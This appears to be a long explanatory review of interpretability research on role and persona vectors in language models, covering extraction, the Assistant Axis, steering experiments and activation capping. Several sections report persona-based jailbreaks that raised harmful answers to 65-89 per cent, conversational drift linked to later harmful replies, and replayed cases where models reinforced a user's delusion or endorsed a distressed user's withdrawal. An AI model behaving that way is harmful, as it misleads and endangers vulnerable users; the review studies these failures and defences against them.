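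A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, receives a randomly chosen description and a type of task, such as "explain" or "design". It writes a request of under 15 words that this person would be likely to make. The researchers collect 128 such requests for each role and compare them with 128 from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. For every layer and every token position after the instruction, they subtract the average activation on the general requests from the average on the role's requests:

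This difference corresponds to (4, 0, 0) in the example, so the vector mainly represents a topic. In the real data, the two sets of requests come from different sources and may also differ in length and style. Any such difference would affect all 29 vectors, because every role is compared with the same 128 general requests.

The vector may also reflect a professional's interests more than any expertise, because the prompt elicits requests relevant to the person's background and interests. For example, a dentist might ask how to design a website for a dental practice, but that request contains little information about how a dentist would treat a toothache.

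The procedure produces a separate vector for each combination of layer and token position, so a 32-layer model has dozens of candidates for each role. Potertì and colleagues choose among them with multiple-choice exam questions from fields such as law, medicine and economics. A candidate qualifies if adding it raises the model's accuracy in the role's field and ablating it does not raise accuracy there. They keep the qualifying candidate that raises accuracy most, and use a separate set of questions for the final test.

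They choose the vector for its effect on exam answers, much as Todd and colleagues chose attention heads for their effect on the next token. A direction that makes the model better at picking the right letter could pass this test without representing a chemist, or even chemistry. They can find a useful vector among the candidates this way, but if the contrast didn't capture the role, the role will still be missing from the vector they choose.

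### Selecting features with a sparse autoencoder

A difference in means produces one direction, which may combine several features that changed together. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating them. It is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations, leaving the language model itself unchanged. An encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the list:

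x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and vᵢ is the direction the decoder has learned for it. The formula leaves out a constant term. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few active features, so the strengths are "sparse", meaning that almost all of them are zero for any given token.

For example, an autoencoder might have three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activation (3, 4) from the first two, with strengths 3 and 4, but the third can do it alone with a strength of 5, and training favours this simpler description. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the text that activates it or the words it makes more probable, but these names are interpretations and can be wrong.

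In *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025), Anyi Wang, Shu and colleagues use public autoencoders with up to 131,000 features to build vectors for two roles: a mathematics teacher for arithmetic problems and a general knowledge quiz contestant for common-sense questions. They run the model on each of 1,000 questions with and without a role prompt, using five versions of the prompt for each role. They record each feature's average strength over the input tokens, leaving out punctuation and very common words.

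Each feature gets a score:

sᵢ = μᵢ + β · δᵢ

μᵢ is the average increase in the feature's strength when the role prompt is present. δᵢ is the increase in the share of inputs on which its strength exceeds a small threshold. The researchers choose β, which sets how much this second measure counts, and use values from 3 to 15.

Suppose a feature for teaching has an average strength of 2 with the role prompt and 0 without it, and exceeds the threshold on 90 per cent of inputs with the prompt and 10 per cent without it. If β is 3, its score is 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4. A feature for equations has an average strength of 5 with the prompt and 4 without it, and exceeds the threshold on every input, with or without the prompt. Its score is 1 + 3 × 0 = 1.

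Anyi Wang and colleagues keep the 15 features with the highest scores and add up their decoder directions:

s = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₁₅v₁₅

The weight αᵢ is the feature's average strength with the role prompt, not the increase caused by the prompt. If both invented features make the top 15, teaching gets a weight of 2 and equations a weight of 5, even though the role prompt raised equations by only 1. The contrast is therefore used only for selection, much like the corrupted prompts in the function-vector method.

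The features' names give some idea of what the vector contains, which a plain difference in means doesn't. The names for the teacher role in Gemma 2 9B include mathematics, teaching, problem solving, analytical thinking, programming and calculus. Those for the contestant role in Gemma 2 2B include quiz, contestant, competition, general and host.

Several of these names look like words from the role prompts. One prompt begins "You are now a contestant in a general knowledge quiz" and makes the user the host, so the contestant's vector seems to include a feature for the user's role. Anyi Wang and colleagues take the teaching features as a sign that their method gives the model a teacher's role, but these features could also come from the words "teacher" and "student" in the prompt.

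### Which tokens and which layer

The features may match the prompt so closely because of where Anyi Wang and colleagues read the activations. They average over the input, and the role prompt is part of the input on only one side of the contrast. Suppose the tokens of a chemistry question average (5, 0, 0) with or without the role prompt, and the tokens of the role prompt itself average (3, 2, 0). If there are equally many of each, the average with the prompt is (4, 1, 0), and the contrast is

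(4, 1, 0) − (5, 0, 0) = (−1, 1, 0)

The chemist's manner appears in the vector even though the prompt had no effect on how the model processed the question. Using five versions of the prompt makes the vector less dependent on any one wording, but all five teacher prompts mention mathematics and students.

Potertì and colleagues avoid this by reading activations only at the tokens between the instruction and the answer. These chat-format tokens are the same for every request, so any difference in their activations must come from the text before them. A vector read at this point can capture information the model has encoded about the request, but not how a role shows up over a whole answer.

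Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all use activations from the model's answers. This ensures that the model has expressed the role or trait, but the activations also reflect the words it used to do so. Chen and colleagues suspect that a persona persists in the model's internal state over many tokens, which would explain why activations from text that already shows a trait can be used to influence later text. They describe the mechanism as unclear.

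The wording of a model's answers can affect the vector extracted from them. Under a role prompt, for example, Llama 3.1 8B's answers often include a phrase that states the role, such as "As a corporate M&A lawyer". When Sampedro Mazon and colleagues had the model always pick the most probable token, 27.5 per cent of the answers used for extraction included such a phrase (29.7 per cent on out-of-domain questions and 16.7 per cent on in-domain ones). Qwen2.5-7B's answers almost never included one.

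The researchers rebuilt Llama's vectors without these answers. The lawyer's vector changed most, but its cosine similarity with the original was still 0.945, so the announcements account for only a small part of its direction. But removing whole answers also changes the mix of questions, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the phrase. In three of the athlete's extractions, at settings with some randomness, every out-of-domain answer that counted towards the vector named the role, so the vector couldn't be rebuilt.

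One way to separate the role from the wording would be to run the same text through the model with and without the role prompt. Lu and colleagues took a related approach, recording the activations of the base version of Gemma 2 27B as it processed answers written by the instruction-trained version. The resulting vectors come from a model that did not write the answers, which suggests that a role vector may partly represent the kind of character the text portrays.

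The choice of layer also varies widely. Lu and colleagues mostly use the middle layer of each model, while Potertì and colleagues use exam questions to choose the layer for each role. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues record every layer. The roles were furthest apart in layers 22 to 24 of Qwen and 23 to 27 of Llama, but after testing different layers and strengths, the researchers inserted the vectors earlier, at layers 19 to 21 of Qwen and layer 12 of Llama.

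Anyi Wang and colleagues read activations much later in the model, at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B (which has only 26 layers) and layer 35 of Gemma 2 9B. Activations this close to the output tend to reflect the words the model is about to produce, which may be another reason the features resemble vocabulary. For example, the top feature for the contestant role directly raises the probability of "quiz" and "trivia".

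### What the judge lets through

Filtering keeps answers in which the model ignored or refused the role out of the role vector, but it also makes the vector depend on what the judge counts as playing the role. Lu and colleagues instruct the judge to distinguish fully from somewhat playing a role by whether the model identifies as an AI, so the vectors for fully played roles come from answers in which it does not. This difference in how the model describes itself may account for part of the contrast between these roles and the default assistant.

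The filter also affects how many answers each vector is built from. Lu and colleagues include a vector if at least ten of 1,200 answers pass, and a vector built from ten answers has the same weight in the mean over roles as one built from a thousand. If only a few unusual answers pass, the vector may represent those answers better than it represents the role.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also require at least ten acceptable answers in each extraction. Under an earlier version of the rule, which accepted only top-scoring answers, Llama never reached ten for any role at a high level of randomness, so the researchers have no Llama vectors for that setting.

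Their weighting makes the distinction between a score of 2 and a score of 3 important. To check it, one of the researchers compared 50 pairs of Qwen's answers without knowing the scores. The judge had given one answer in each pair a 3 and the other a 2. The researcher had a preference in 49 pairs and agreed with the judge on 38 of them. This suggests that the scores carry information about the role, though the answers came from the steering tests and there was no second rater. Confusing a 2 with a 3 also matters less than wrongly keeping or rejecting an answer, because it changes only the answer's weight.

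### What counts as the default

Qwen2.5-7B has a standard system prompt that identifies the model. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues keep this line in the default prompt but replace it in their role prompts. They acknowledge that a Qwen role vector may therefore represent both the presence of a role and the absence of the usual identity line.

Suppose the identity line makes the model act more firmly as an assistant, which shifts its default activation on the chemistry question from (5, 0, 0) to (5, 0, −1). The contrast becomes

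(5, 2, 1) − (5, 0, −1) = (0, 2, 2)

Half of the last coordinate now comes from dropping the identity line. Subtracting the mean over roles would remove that half, because every role prompt lacks the line. Keeping the line in every role prompt would also remove that half, but the model would then receive two descriptions of itself.

Llama 3.1 8B has no such line, so its default prompt is only the sentence about bullets and short paragraphs. This avoids the identity problem, but the role prompt is still much longer and more detailed than the default prompt. Some of what the role vectors share could therefore come from following any long system prompt. A prompt of similar length that described something other than a role would test this.

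Lu and colleagues average over several defaults instead of using one. They collect 1,200 ordinary answers, a fifth with no system prompt and the rest under four prompts such as "You are a large language model" and "Respond as yourself". This makes the result less dependent on any single wording. But some of the prompts tell the model that it is an AI, so the averaged default still includes some instruction about identity.

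## What do role vectors have in common, and what tells one role from another?

When a model takes on a role, part of the change in its activations may be the same for every role, because a lawyer, a cashier and a pirate all replace the default assistant. The rest should depend on the role. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues separated these two parts for six occupations in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Lu and colleagues looked for the main ways 275 characters differ from each other and from the default assistant in three larger models.

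### Telling similar occupations apart

A role vector is of little use if repeating the extraction gives a different direction. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted each role 30 times at each of several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next token. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the 30 extractions are nearly identical and their agreement is weak evidence that the direction is stable. At a temperature of 1.0, two extractions of the same role had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.98 in Qwen, depending on the role, and 0.91 to 0.95 in Llama. These are angles of about 12 to 25 degrees. Averaging removes most of the remaining noise. When they split a role's 30 extractions at random into two halves and averaged each half, the two averages were within about 7 degrees of each other.

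All 30 extractions use the same role prompt and questions, so their agreement shows only that the vector doesn't depend much on which answers the model writes. A different description of the same lawyer might still produce a different vector.

The six roles include two pairs that should be hard to tell apart. A mergers and acquisitions lawyer and a professor of corporate law know the same field but approach it differently. The law professor and a general professor share an academic manner but not a field.

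| At temperature 1.0 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between lawyer and law professor | 49–53° | 37° |
| Angle between general professor and law professor | 54–58° | 42° |
| In-domain and out-of-domain vectors, same role (cosine) | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| In-domain and out-of-domain vectors, different roles (cosine) | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The angles are larger than the differences between repeated extractions, though the gap is narrower in Llama. In both models, every extraction was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's, even when the researchers left that extraction out of the average.

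The lower half of the table shows a test of whether a role vector represents more than a topic. The lawyer's in-domain and out-of-domain vectors were much more alike than vectors from different roles. They should have had little in common if the lawyer's vector were mostly about law. Vectors from only 15 out-of-domain questions were about as reproducible as those from the 15 in-domain questions, even though the role hardly shows in most out-of-domain answers.

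This is good evidence against the simplest topic explanation, but the role vectors could still partly reflect topic, because a model playing a lawyer may use legal vocabulary in an answer about sport.

Matching vectors across the two sets of questions worked for all six roles in Qwen and for five in Llama. The exception was the cashier, whose out-of-domain vectors were usually closer to another role's in-domain average. Only 20 per cent matched correctly at a temperature of 1.0. The error disappeared when the researchers subtracted the average of all six role vectors from each one. The cashier's vector evidently contained information about the role, but a much larger component shared by all the roles obscured it.

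### The direction that six occupations share

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues call the average of the six role vectors the shared direction. At a temperature of 1.0, it accounts for 36 to 76 per cent of each vector's squared length in Qwen and 65 to 84 per cent in Llama. Squared length is convenient because the squared lengths of a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the squared length of the whole vector.

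Suppose a role vector has three coordinates, for what all roles share, what is specific to the lawyer and what is specific to the professor:

- lawyer: (4, 3, 0)
- professor: (4, 0, 3)

Each vector has a squared length of 25. The shared coordinate contributes 16 of this, or 64 per cent. The cosine similarity between the vectors is also 16/25 = 0.64, an angle of about 50 degrees. Setting the shared coordinate to zero leaves (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), which are at right angles.

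The real lawyer and law professor vectors in Qwen are also about 50 degrees apart. Subtracting the average of the six roles increases that angle to between 78 and 80 degrees, while the two professors end up 85 to 87 degrees apart. Some increase is expected, because six vectors of equal length that add up to zero must have an average pairwise cosine similarity of −0.2, which corresponds to an angle of about 102 degrees. The lawyer and law professor are still fairly close compared with that, so they share something that the other roles don't, perhaps a connection to law.

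The percentages also need a baseline, because each role vector contributes to the average it is compared with. If the six vectors were equal in length and at right angles to each other, they would have nothing in common, but each would still have a sixth of its squared length, about 17 per cent, along their average. The measured shares are all well above this.

The meaning of the shared direction is less clear. It hardly changes with temperature, and its correlation with answer length is only 0.10 to 0.20. The request for bullets or short paragraphs can't explain the direction, because every prompt includes that request. Qwen's role prompts omit an identity line, which could shift all six roles in the same way. But Llama has no such line to omit, and its shared direction accounts for even more of each vector. The length and detail of the role prompts remain a possible cause in both models.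 Sampedro Mazon and colleagues say the direction is consistent with a general shift that comes with taking on any role, but they did not identify it further.

To find out whether the shared or the role-specific part of a role vector affects behaviour, the researchers added each separately to Qwen's activations and sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0. They counted an answer as a success if the judge gave it the top score for expressing the role and at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. Without any vector, 9.3 per cent of answers succeeded. The whole vector raised this by 22.8 percentage points, the role-specific part by 16.9 and the shared part by 4.4. A random vector raised it by 2.4 points, which was not distinguishable from no effect.

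The shared part makes up much of the vector's length but has little effect on whether the model expresses the role. Injecting it raised success by at most 8.9 points for any role, while the effect of the role-specific part ranged from 3.3 to 50.0 points. Size can't explain the shared part's weak result, because it was on average about 14 per cent larger when injected.

However, the scoring favours the role-specific part. A judge who looks for the habits of a mergers lawyer gives no credit to an answer that has only become less like an assistant's in general. The shared part could have a substantial effect that this test doesn't measure. The researchers ran the comparison in only one model and at one temperature. They also injected the two parts at unequal sizes, so the gains don't show exactly how much each part contributes to the whole effect.

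### A space of characters

Six occupations are too few to show how characters differ in general. Lu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to each model's role vectors. The components are perpendicular to each other and ordered by how much of the variation they explain.

For example, the vectors (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) average to zero, and their squared lengths add up to 40. The first coordinate accounts for 32 of this, so the first component explains 80 per cent of the variance.

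Explaining 70 per cent of the variance among role vectors took 4 components in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. These numbers are small compared with the hundreds of vectors and the thousands of coordinates in each. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what counts as an individual in a language model, treats the small number of components as a sign that roles form a structured space, rich enough to distinguish characters but constrained enough to study. However, the number varies widely between models, and the result applies to averages over many answers, which hide much of the variation within a role.

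The first component is very similar in all three models. Fantastical characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan are at one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant are at the other. Lu and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity of every role vector with the component in each model, then correlated these values between models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair.

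Later components match less well across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings, such as the swarm and the hive, to individuals, such as the teenager, and the two models' versions have a correlation of 0.89. Gemma's second component instead separates informal roles, such as chef and bartender, from systematic ones, such as theorist. The correlation between Qwen's and Llama's third components falls to 0.56, and neither resembles Gemma's. The researchers named the components by looking at the roles at each end, so the names are only interpretations.

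Lu and colleagues then projected the model's default activation onto the components. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the two most extreme roles along a component, the default was 0.03 from the nearest end on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from it on the other nine they checked. The roles therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the ordinary assistant.

Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers built the vectors. Many roles have separate "fully" and "somewhat" vectors, so the data already contain the difference between identifying as an AI and not doing so, which could influence the first component. The choice of characters also matters, because vectors from a list without ghosts and leviathans would vary less in this direction.

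A separate analysis of 240 traits makes it less likely that these explanations are complete. Its first component also runs from assistant-like qualities, such as conscientious, methodical and calm, to qualities such as flippant and bitter. Because trait vectors contrast a trait with its opposite, they should depend much less on whether the model calls itself an AI.

The components also look nearly the same in a model that hasn't been trained as an assistant. In the base version of Gemma 2 27B, the first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruction-trained version. The two versions' vectors for the same role had a similarity above 0.99, but this is weaker evidence, since raw averages are nearly parallel even when the roles differ. Lu and colleagues conclude that models probably learn these distinctions from their original training text. However,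 the base model only read the instruction-trained version's answers, so the experiment shows that it can represent the differences between characters but doesn't test whether it would produce the same range of characters itself.

In ordinary conversations, these components explain only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance in activations, measured across 18,777 assistant answers from a public chat dataset. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers. People also rarely ask the model to play roles such as a leviathan in these conversations, so its activations should vary less along these components than they did in the experiment.

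Other researchers have started to use the components and role vectors as a coordinate system. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) projects activations onto the first three role components and trains small probes on the three resulting numbers to detect deception or sycophancy. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) uses 275 role directions to describe written advice as Olmo-3-7B-Instruct processes it. Both first subtract the average over all roles so that the part common to every role doesn't dominate the measurements.

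This approach assumes that roles differ along straight directions. *PersonaManifold* (2026) instead treats about 2,000 personas as points on a curved surface and steers along paths on that surface. The difference matters when combining roles. If all personas were on a circle of radius 1, the average of personas at (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be (0.5, 0.5). That point is about 0.71 from the centre, inside the circle, where there are no personas.

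A role may also change what the directions mean. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) proposes that adopting a viewpoint rotates the directions that represent concepts, so a direction extracted under one persona may not work under another. This would be a problem for any measurement that applies one fixed direction to every character.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues compute the Assistant Axis at each layer by subtracting the mean activation for fully played roles from the default activation, without using principal components. Subtracting two averages always gives some vector, so the finding is that this one points in roughly the same direction as the first principal component. Their cosine similarity was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero.

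The two directions measure different things, however, as an invented example with two coordinates shows:

- consultant: (1, 0)
- teacher: (3, 0)
- ghost: (8, 0)
- default assistant: (0, 5)

The roles differ only in the first coordinate, so the first component is (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The average role is (4, 0), and the Assistant Axis is (0, 5) − (4, 0) = (−4, 5). Its cosine similarity with (−1, 0) is about 0.62. The first coordinate places the characters on a scale from consultant to ghost. The second represents whatever separates the default from all the roles equally, such as identifying as an AI. A similarity of 0.71 would mean that about half of the axis's squared length lies along the first component.

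In one other model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first component didn't clearly separate assistant-like characters from the rest, and the default activation wasn't at either end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend subtracting the averages, which always compares the default with the roles, whatever the first component represents. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction from assistant and roleplay answers but uses it only as a measuring scale, without claiming that it is the only correct direction for the assistant. It also uses sparse-autoencoder features to shift the model between the assistant and roleplay characters. Its results suggest that the model distinguishes the two partly through the same mechanisms that separate an assistant's answer from a story.

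### Steering away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by adding it at a middle layer and at every token position. They chose 50 roles near the assistant end, including researcher, debugger and lawyer, because models usually accept such roles but still identify as an AI. They wrote four system prompts for each role and followed each prompt with one of five questions, such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?"

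Steering away from the assistant end made all three models more likely to abandon their usual identity. When told to act as a debugger and asked for its name, Qwen normally gave its own. With steering, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Gemma usually adopted nonhuman identities and rarely claimed to be a person. Llama was the most likely to change identity, and it adopted human and nonhuman identities about equally often.

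At higher steering strengths, the models often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. The debugger, for example, called itself C-17 and prayed to "the god of the code". This style may show what lies far from the assistant in the model's range of characters, but a very large push also takes activations outside their normal range. The tests used the first component as the comparison direction. It had similar effects, but it is too close to the axis to show what a random vector of the same size would do.

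Steering along the axis also affects how often the models give harmful answers. On 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts, the three models did so 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when given only the harmful question. Steering towards the assistant end significantly reduced the rate. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, though refusals rose slightly in some models.

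Lu and colleagues took the axis from instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the assistant end produced more completions about being a therapist or consultant, more about being friendly or helpful, and fewer about religious or spiritual purposes. The researchers suggest that the axis starts as a direction for helpful human characters and becomes associated with being an AI during post-training.

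### Is the shared direction the Assistant Axis?

The direction shared by the six occupations is also a comparison between roles and the default assistant, with the opposite sign:

shared direction = mean(occupations − default)

If the two studies had used the same model and roles, this direction would be almost exactly the reverse of the Assistant Axis. But they used different models, and six benign occupations are a narrow selection from a range of roles that includes ghosts and swarms. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues mention comparing the two directions as a way to identify the shared one, but no one has yet tested whether they match.

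The match might be only partial, because lawyers and researchers are already near the assistant end among the 275 characters. In the invented example, the shift from the default assistant at (0, 5) to the consultant at (1, 0) is (1, −5), while the shift to the ghost is (8, −5). A shared direction built from consultants and similar professionals would therefore mostly contain the second coordinate, which separates the default from every role, and little of the difference between a consultant and a ghost.

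The steering results don't settle the question because the experiments measured different things. Steering with the shared direction did little to make Qwen2.5-7B behave like someone in a particular occupation, such as a cashier, whereas steering along the Assistant Axis clearly changed how the larger models described themselves when asked who they were. A more direct test would be to compute the Assistant Axis in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and compare its direction with the one the six occupations share.

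### Drift during conversations

The model's position along the Assistant Axis can also change without a role prompt. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems, or philosophical questions about AI. They ran 100 conversations on each subject and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. At each turn, they averaged the activations over the answer's tokens and projected the average onto the axis.

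In coding conversations, the models stayed close to their default position. They mostly stayed there in writing conversations too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. In conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, all three models moved away from the assistant end. Llama moved furthest in those about the nature of AI.

The model's position depended more on the latest user message than on its previous position, although the word "drift" suggests gradual movement. Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages per model into numerical summaries of their meaning. These summaries explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the model's position in its next answer, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far it moved from its previous answer. The model tended to be near the assistant end after requests for checklists,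 technical explanations and edits, and far from it after users disclosed painful feelings, asked for a particular author's voice or pressed it to describe its own experience.

The axis may therefore partly measure the kind of answer a message calls for. A reply to a distressed person differs in tone and wording from a debugging checklist, even if the model is the same helpful assistant in both. To test whether position on the axis was related to later harmful behavior, the researchers assigned the model a role and asked an unrelated question in the first turn, then made a harmful request in the second. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second answer was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. When the first answer was near the assistant end, the second was very rarely harmful.

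A correlation of that size leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the particular role makes a large difference. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. Distance from the assistant shows that the model has left its usual character but doesn't identify the new one.

The stability of coding conversations may not extend to longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied long coding sessions in which 23 frontier models from ten organisations worked as agents. Some models drifted substantially, mainly in behaviour related to their identity and style. Compacting the earlier context didn't reliably reverse the drift. A single exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the usual style, though it seemed to work as a general reset rather than a specific correction for drift. The study measured behaviour rather than activations,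 so the drift may not have been along the Assistant Axis.

### Keeping the model near the assistant end

Constant steering towards the assistant changes every activation, including those that are already normal. Activation capping changes only activations that fall below a threshold τ along the axis:

h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1. Despite its name, capping sets a lower limit, τ, on the projection of h onto v. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5. The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2, which is 3 below the threshold, so capping adds 3v and gives (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is 5. If the projection were 7, the minimum in the formula would be zero and the activation would stay the same.

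Lu and colleagues found that they had to apply the limit at several layers at once. The best settings used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections from 912,000 answers, some given as the default assistant and some as other characters. They report that this is close to the default assistant's average. That is surprisingly low, given that the default lies at the edge of the space of characters.

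With these settings, the rate of harmful answers to the jailbreak prompts fell by nearly 60 per cent. If that rate started between 65 and 89 per cent, roughly a quarter to a third of the answers would still have been harmful. Overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some rose slightly. But the researchers used the same measures to choose the settings, so the results may somewhat overstate the benefit. Limiting activations along the first component instead of the Assistant Axis reduced harmful answers less.

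They also replayed several troubling conversations, using the same user messages but with the limit in place. In one original conversation, Qwen encouraged a simulated user who believed they had discovered a new theory of AI sentience. With capping, it answered more cautiously and stopped reinforcing the belief. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to withdraw from the world, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. These are individual examples, but they show that the limit can change behaviour in conversations without a role prompt.

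None of the four capability tests measures role-play. A limit that keeps a model close to its default assistant persona might also make the model worse at harmless requests to play a poet or a pirate.

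## Does adding a role vector make the model play the role?

Adding a role vector to a model's activations may do little, even if researchers can reproduce the vector and tell it apart from its neighbours. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested the same six occupations in two models. In Qwen2.5-7B, at the best setting, the vector made the model express the role about as often as a role prompt did, except on questions from the role's own field, where the prompt worked much better. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector had almost no effect.

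### How the test works

Each model answered 90 questions in each of the six roles, under five conditions:

- unsteered, with the default prompt and no vector
- prompted, with the role assigned by the system prompt
- steered, with the role vector and no role prompt
- prompt plus vector, with both
- random direction, with a random vector of the same size in place of the role vector

This gives 540 answers per condition, 90 of them to in-domain questions.

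The model processes the prompt without the vector, so its first token is unaffected. The researchers add the vector at every step after that. A strength of 0.3 means that the added vector is 30 per cent as long as a typical activation at that layer, which is roughly three times the shift that a role prompt causes. The researchers tested different strengths on a separate set of questions and chose the one with the highest success rate among those that kept average coherence above a minimum. They used the same strength for all six roles.

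As in the test of the vector's separate parts, an answer counts as a success only if it gets the top role score of 3 and a coherence score of at least 75. Accepting a role score of 2 would be too lenient, because at a temperature of 1.0 the judge gave that score to 92 per cent of unsteered Qwen's out-of-domain answers, even though the model had no role. The filter used to extract the vectors is weaker for the same reason, since it accepts answers with a score of 2.

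The study is a preprint and covers only two small models, six harmless occupations and questions in English. A single judge model provides all the scores. The researchers count a difference as an effect only if its 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero, but they don't correct for multiple comparisons.

### Steering and prompting in Qwen

| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1.0 | Success, all questions | Success, in-domain | Success, out-of-domain | Judge identifies the role |
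|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 9.3% | 18.9% | 7.3% | 17.0% |
| Random direction | 11.7% | – | – | 16.1% |
| Steered | 32.0% | 55.6% | 27.3% | 36.9% |
| Prompted | 34.6% | 80.0% | 25.6% | 37.8% |
| Prompt plus vector | 42.4% | 80.0% | 34.9% | 49.8% |

The role vector more than tripled the success rate, while a random vector of the same size had no distinguishable effect. The researchers also scored each answer against the other five roles, because a lawyer vector that only made the model more fluent or confident should also raise its scores as a cashier or an athlete. The gain on the intended role was 22.8 percentage points, which exceeded the average gain on the other roles by 24.7 points, so scores for the other roles must have fallen slightly on average.

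In another check, a judge that didn't know the intended role chose which of the six roles each answer sounded like. Random guessing would be right 16.7 per cent of the time. On in-domain questions, the judge identified the intended role in 65.6 per cent of answers even with the random vector, presumably from the topic of the question, so in-domain accuracy is a poor measure of the role vector's effect. Out of domain, the topic suggests the wrong role, and the judge identified the intended one in only 6.2 per cent of unsteered answers. Steering raised this to 25.3 per cent, almost the same as prompting at 26.4 per cent.

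Steering and prompting also have similar overall success rates, but five sixths of the questions are out of domain, which hides the prompt's large advantage in the role's own field. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the prompt does better there because it spells out how the role reasons about its own subject. The vector may also do worse because it averages over both kinds of question. The averaging probably has little effect, since the vector has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the average in-domain vector, but the researchers didn't try injecting the in-domain vector alone.

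A temperature of 1.0 is the most favourable setting for steering. At temperatures of 0 and 0.5, the vector raised success by 16.3 and 19.1 points, but the prompt beat it by 10.9 and 8.5 points. At 1.5, the coherence requirement limited the strength to 0.1, and the gain wasn't distinguishable from zero.

### Adding a weak vector to the prompt

A role prompt combined with a weak role vector worked best, usually at a strength of 0.15. This raised success by 5.0 to 7.8 points over the prompt alone in five of the seven pairings of model and temperature. In the other two, Qwen at temperature 1.5 and Llama at temperature 1.0, the answers were not coherent enough at any vector strength.

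On Qwen at a temperature of 1.0, the whole gain came from out-of-domain questions. Answers with the vector were longer, averaging 256 tokens compared with 227 without it, and a longer answer has more room to show a role. The researchers therefore looked only at out-of-domain pairs in which adding the vector didn't make the answer longer. In Qwen, a gain of 12.4 points remained. In Llama at a temperature of zero, the gain shrank to 1.8 points, which wasn't distinguishable from zero, so length explains at least part of the improvement there.

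The combination makes answers somewhat less coherent. Qwen's average coherence fell from 95.3 to 91.7, and the share of answers below the threshold of 75 rose from 3.1 to 9.8 per cent. Those answers already count as failures in the success rate, but the prompt alone might still be better for an application that needs every answer to make sense.

Steering can also make a model follow other kinds of instruction more often. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tested instructions about the format of an answer. The small model Phi-3-mini followed 72.5 per cent of them with the prompt alone and 89.8 per cent with a trained steering vector added. According to earlier work summarised in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors generalise best when the model already shows the target behaviour without steering. A prompt that starts the behaviour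 may therefore help the vector work better.

### Why does Llama hardly respond?

In Llama, steering alone had a distinguishable effect only at a temperature of zero, where it raised success by 7.0 points at a strength of 0.5. The judge identified the role in 26.5 per cent of these answers, compared with 17.2 per cent without steering. Out of domain, it identified the role in only 16.4 per cent, which is no better than chance. At temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, success rose by 1.1 and 0.2 points, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero. The role prompt beat the vector by 19 to 20 points at every temperature.

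Some of the prompt's lead over steering in role identification comes from answers that state the role outright. At a temperature of zero, 24.1 per cent of Llama's prompted answers do this. None of the steered answers do. On out-of-domain questions where neither answer stated the role, the prompt's lead fell from 31.6 to 10.3 points.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the weak steering. The vectors don't seem to be the problem, since repeated extractions agree and each vector is closest to its own role's average. A poor choice of layer or strength probably doesn't fully explain it either. The researchers tried 103 combinations in Llama, and none raised the average role score above the unsteered level, whereas 37 of 70 did in Qwen. The Llama result seems inconsistent with that model's small gain at a temperature of zero, unless the search used different questions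 or temperatures.

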